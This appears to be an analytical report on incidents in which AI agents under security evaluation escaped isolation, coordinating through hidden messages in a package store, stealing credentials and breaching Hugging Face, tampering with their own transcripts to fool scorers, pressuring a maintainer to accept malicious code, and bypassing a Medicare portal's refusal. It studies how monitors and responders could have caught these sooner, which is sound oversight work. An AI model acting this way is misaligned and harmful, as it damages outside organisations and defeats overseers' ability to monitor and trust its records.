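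OpenAI does not explain why the test was allowed to continue on 27 June. One plausible reason is that the agents' task was to attack software, so a network scan could look like part of the job. An internal team had seen an agent using the message board around 26 May, and the responders saw the board again on 27 June. Yet OpenAI writes that in early July the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know the board existed or what the messages meant. The repair of 5 and 6 July closed the route agents had used to become administrators and took away their shared password, but within three days agents had found another way to leave messages.

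On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03. At 14:43, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's storage for passwords and keys, including credentials for the security monitoring tool. Responders did not begin stopping the tests until 17:37. They would probably have prevented the agents from reading the secrets if they had stopped the tests within an hour of the alert.

OpenAI also had a monitor that read agents' reasoning, but it had focused on internal coding agents rather than research runs. The March figure of less than 0.1% of traffic going unmonitored applied only to those coding agents and did not cover tests like ExploitGym. The filters and automatic reviewer that OpenAI uses in its products were not running either.

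OpenAI claims that its current reasoning monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is believable, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident, and it gives no false alarm rate. An earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI therefore now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This step was missing from its range of responses in June.

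### Which messages would have shown it earliest

OpenAI's list of events includes several that a monitor of coordination events could have flagged before 11 July. This is an inference, because neither investigation tested how well such a monitor would have worked.

| Date | Coordination event | Time before agents first obtained Hugging Face's internal data |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | An agent leaves a note in the store asking for a missing file, and other agents begin to find such notes | About 60 days |
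| 17 June | Two agents exchange messages in both directions | 24 days |
| 26 June | Agents share a method of reaching the internet | 15 days |
| 8 July | An agent leaves the first message in the rebuilt store | 2.5 days |

Agents that are supposed to be isolated should not coordinate at all, so even one coordination event is a violation, and no baseline is needed to identify it. Comparing message totals with past ones might even have been misleading. When OpenAI reviewed one of the research model's training runs, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly level while the more serious kind had risen sharply.

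Messages would have been hard to recognise. Until early July, many of the agents shared one credential, so the store's own log could not have shown which of them had written a note. After the rebuild, agents wrote messages using only the permissions they needed to install packages, so a monitor would have had to distinguish requests for real packages from requests for invented names.

This would have been easy to spot by the end. A copy of the relevant part of the store, made on 20 July, contained about 20 million entries. About 1.2 million of them belonged to the message board, and METR estimates that fewer than 5% of the rest looked like ordinary use. A single note in May, among many genuine packages, would have been much harder to spot.

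The most realistic opportunity was therefore probably 8 July. Responders had known about a message board for eleven days and had just rebuilt the store that contained it. An alarm for any new message between agents would have given OpenAI two and a half days to stop the tests.

### Reconstructing the attack afterwards

Three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. If the average was 5 million tokens, one person reading full-time at 250 words a minute would need about 160 years to finish.

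The investigators left most of the transcript reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of about 400,000 dollars in computing credits, or roughly 300 dollars per transcript. These agents wrote over a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to understand, and made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

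The analysing agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-looking description. The analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysing agent then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. The risk of shared blind spots was especially high here, because GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack. METR did not catch the analysing agents lying, but is not confident that it would have noticed if they had.

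Even so, METR writes that the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI help. The broad outline seems reliable because it rests on tens of thousands of messages whose authors the investigators could often identify. Individual anecdotes and estimates of motive are less certain.

The records had gaps as well:

- **Missing activity:** Most transcripts lacked small pieces, partly because resets of the agents' environments had erased recent entries. By tracing 100 random messages to their authors, METR estimated that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.
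- **Other channels:** Some agents exchanged files through outside services, which the copy of the message board did not include.
- **Missing times:** The transcripts gave no times for individual actions. The investigators reconstructed them and checked the method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.
- **A late copy:** OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained control of the system that held it. METR thinks it unlikely that they changed the messages in any important way, but can't rule it out.

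METR also could not find out why so many agents stopped at once early on 12 July.

### Transcripts that agents had altered

METR found clear evidence of alteration in at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7% of those it evaluated. All the alterations it found were small tests and easy to recognise. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the automated search that produced the count missed several cases the investigators knew about. More skilful alterations would also have been harder to find.

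At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. In the cases METR saw, the agents wanted to deceive the automated scorer, not human readers. This is only mildly reassuring, because an altered transcript misleads any investigator who relies on it, whether or not the agent meant it to.

OpenAI's technical report seems to contradict METR on this point, stating that none of the tampering attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. The two accounts could both be true if OpenAI was describing different runs, or if its monitors used a different record from the transcripts METR received. The question remains open because METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside the investigation's scope.

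Tamper-evident records would not have helped, because the entries were already false when they were written. METR also had no independent record to check most of the altered transcripts against. It had only the transcripts themselves and whatever the agents had written about their tests.

### What the investigators were allowed to examine

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. METR says the agreed period was 26 June to 13 July, but that nearly all the transcripts it read dated from 7 July or later. The investigation's scope excluded the May message boards, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems and the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards.

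OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty, though the private version had over a hundred. The investigators could not run the research model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers no longer had access to it.

METR answers that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where noted in the report, and that OpenAI twice invited the investigators back and gave them more data. METR accepted computing credits but no payment. It also admits that it depends on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in future. These concerns influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but METR stands by its findings.

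The answer is persuasive for the questions METR was allowed to investigate, such as how the agents collaborated, but it doesn't help explain why OpenAI took so long to notice. The evidence on that delay comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Its account of the decision on 27 June is still fairly credible, because a company has little reason to invent a mistake of its own.

### An alert at AISI and one hour to stop

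AISI, a UK government body that tests AI models, had given seven models a cybersecurity challenge in 122 runs. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters, according to its *Incident Report*. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the person who had to approve it, but that person refused.

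On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reading the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious code change. According to AISI, it ended all the runs and isolated the machines within one hour of the alert. However, the unauthorised behaviour had begun on 25 July, three days before the alert.

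At OpenAI, too, the alert of 27 June had come from general security monitoring, and responders had traced it to a particular test. The main difference is that AISI stopped everything first and worked out the details later. Its decision was easier in some ways, because the agent's activity on GitHub plainly affected outsiders and ending 122 runs is far less disruptive than halting a test with tens of thousands of agents. AISI also had a warning, since OpenAI had disclosed its own incident a week earlier.

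Detection also depended partly on luck, because the alert was triggered by the agent's use of Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. Without those restrictions, its traffic might have looked like the ordinary downloads that AISI had allowed. AISI acknowledges that a monitor watching the test as it ran could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. Agents also coordinated with each other. One left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

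### Records that nobody had read

Anthropic had evidence of its incidents for up to about three months before anyone looked for it. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic began a review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and by the next day had found three incidents, involving six runs. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it to them.

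In four of the six runs, a fictional target had the same name as a real company, and the agents broke into that company's systems. In another, an agent published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. In the last, an agent scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real. The first two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed anything.

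Random checks would have been a poor way to find these runs. Reading 1% of the 141,006 runs would have had only about a 6% chance of including any of the six. A rule that flagged outside connections would have been far better, because a test that is supposed to have no internet access should produce none. A monitor that read the agents' reasoning would also have had a good chance, because in all four runs against the first company the agent eventually wrote that the system was real, and then carried on. Anthropic lists network checks and real-time monitoring among the measures that could have exposed the problem sooner.

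In the Medicare case, there was also a delay between noticing the departure and reporting it. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending found a way around the portal's refusal to give it access. The portal holds aggregated statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*, the agent also wrote files to an internal server. The government's own systems had not detected the intrusion, and its investigation will examine why.

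OpenAI took about eight weeks to find the activity and another four to tell the Australian government. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post drawing on OpenAI's statement and Guardian reporting, describes the notice as a five-paragraph email to a public inbox. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, read it the next day, informed the national cybersecurity authorities on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September.

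OpenAI says it wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account, but concedes that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Waiting for certainty is understandable, but until the affected organisation is told, it doesn't know to check its own records and may soon delete some of them. The invoice firm could avoid this by deciding in advance whom to tell about a suspected breach, which contact to use, and how many days it can take to report even incomplete findings.
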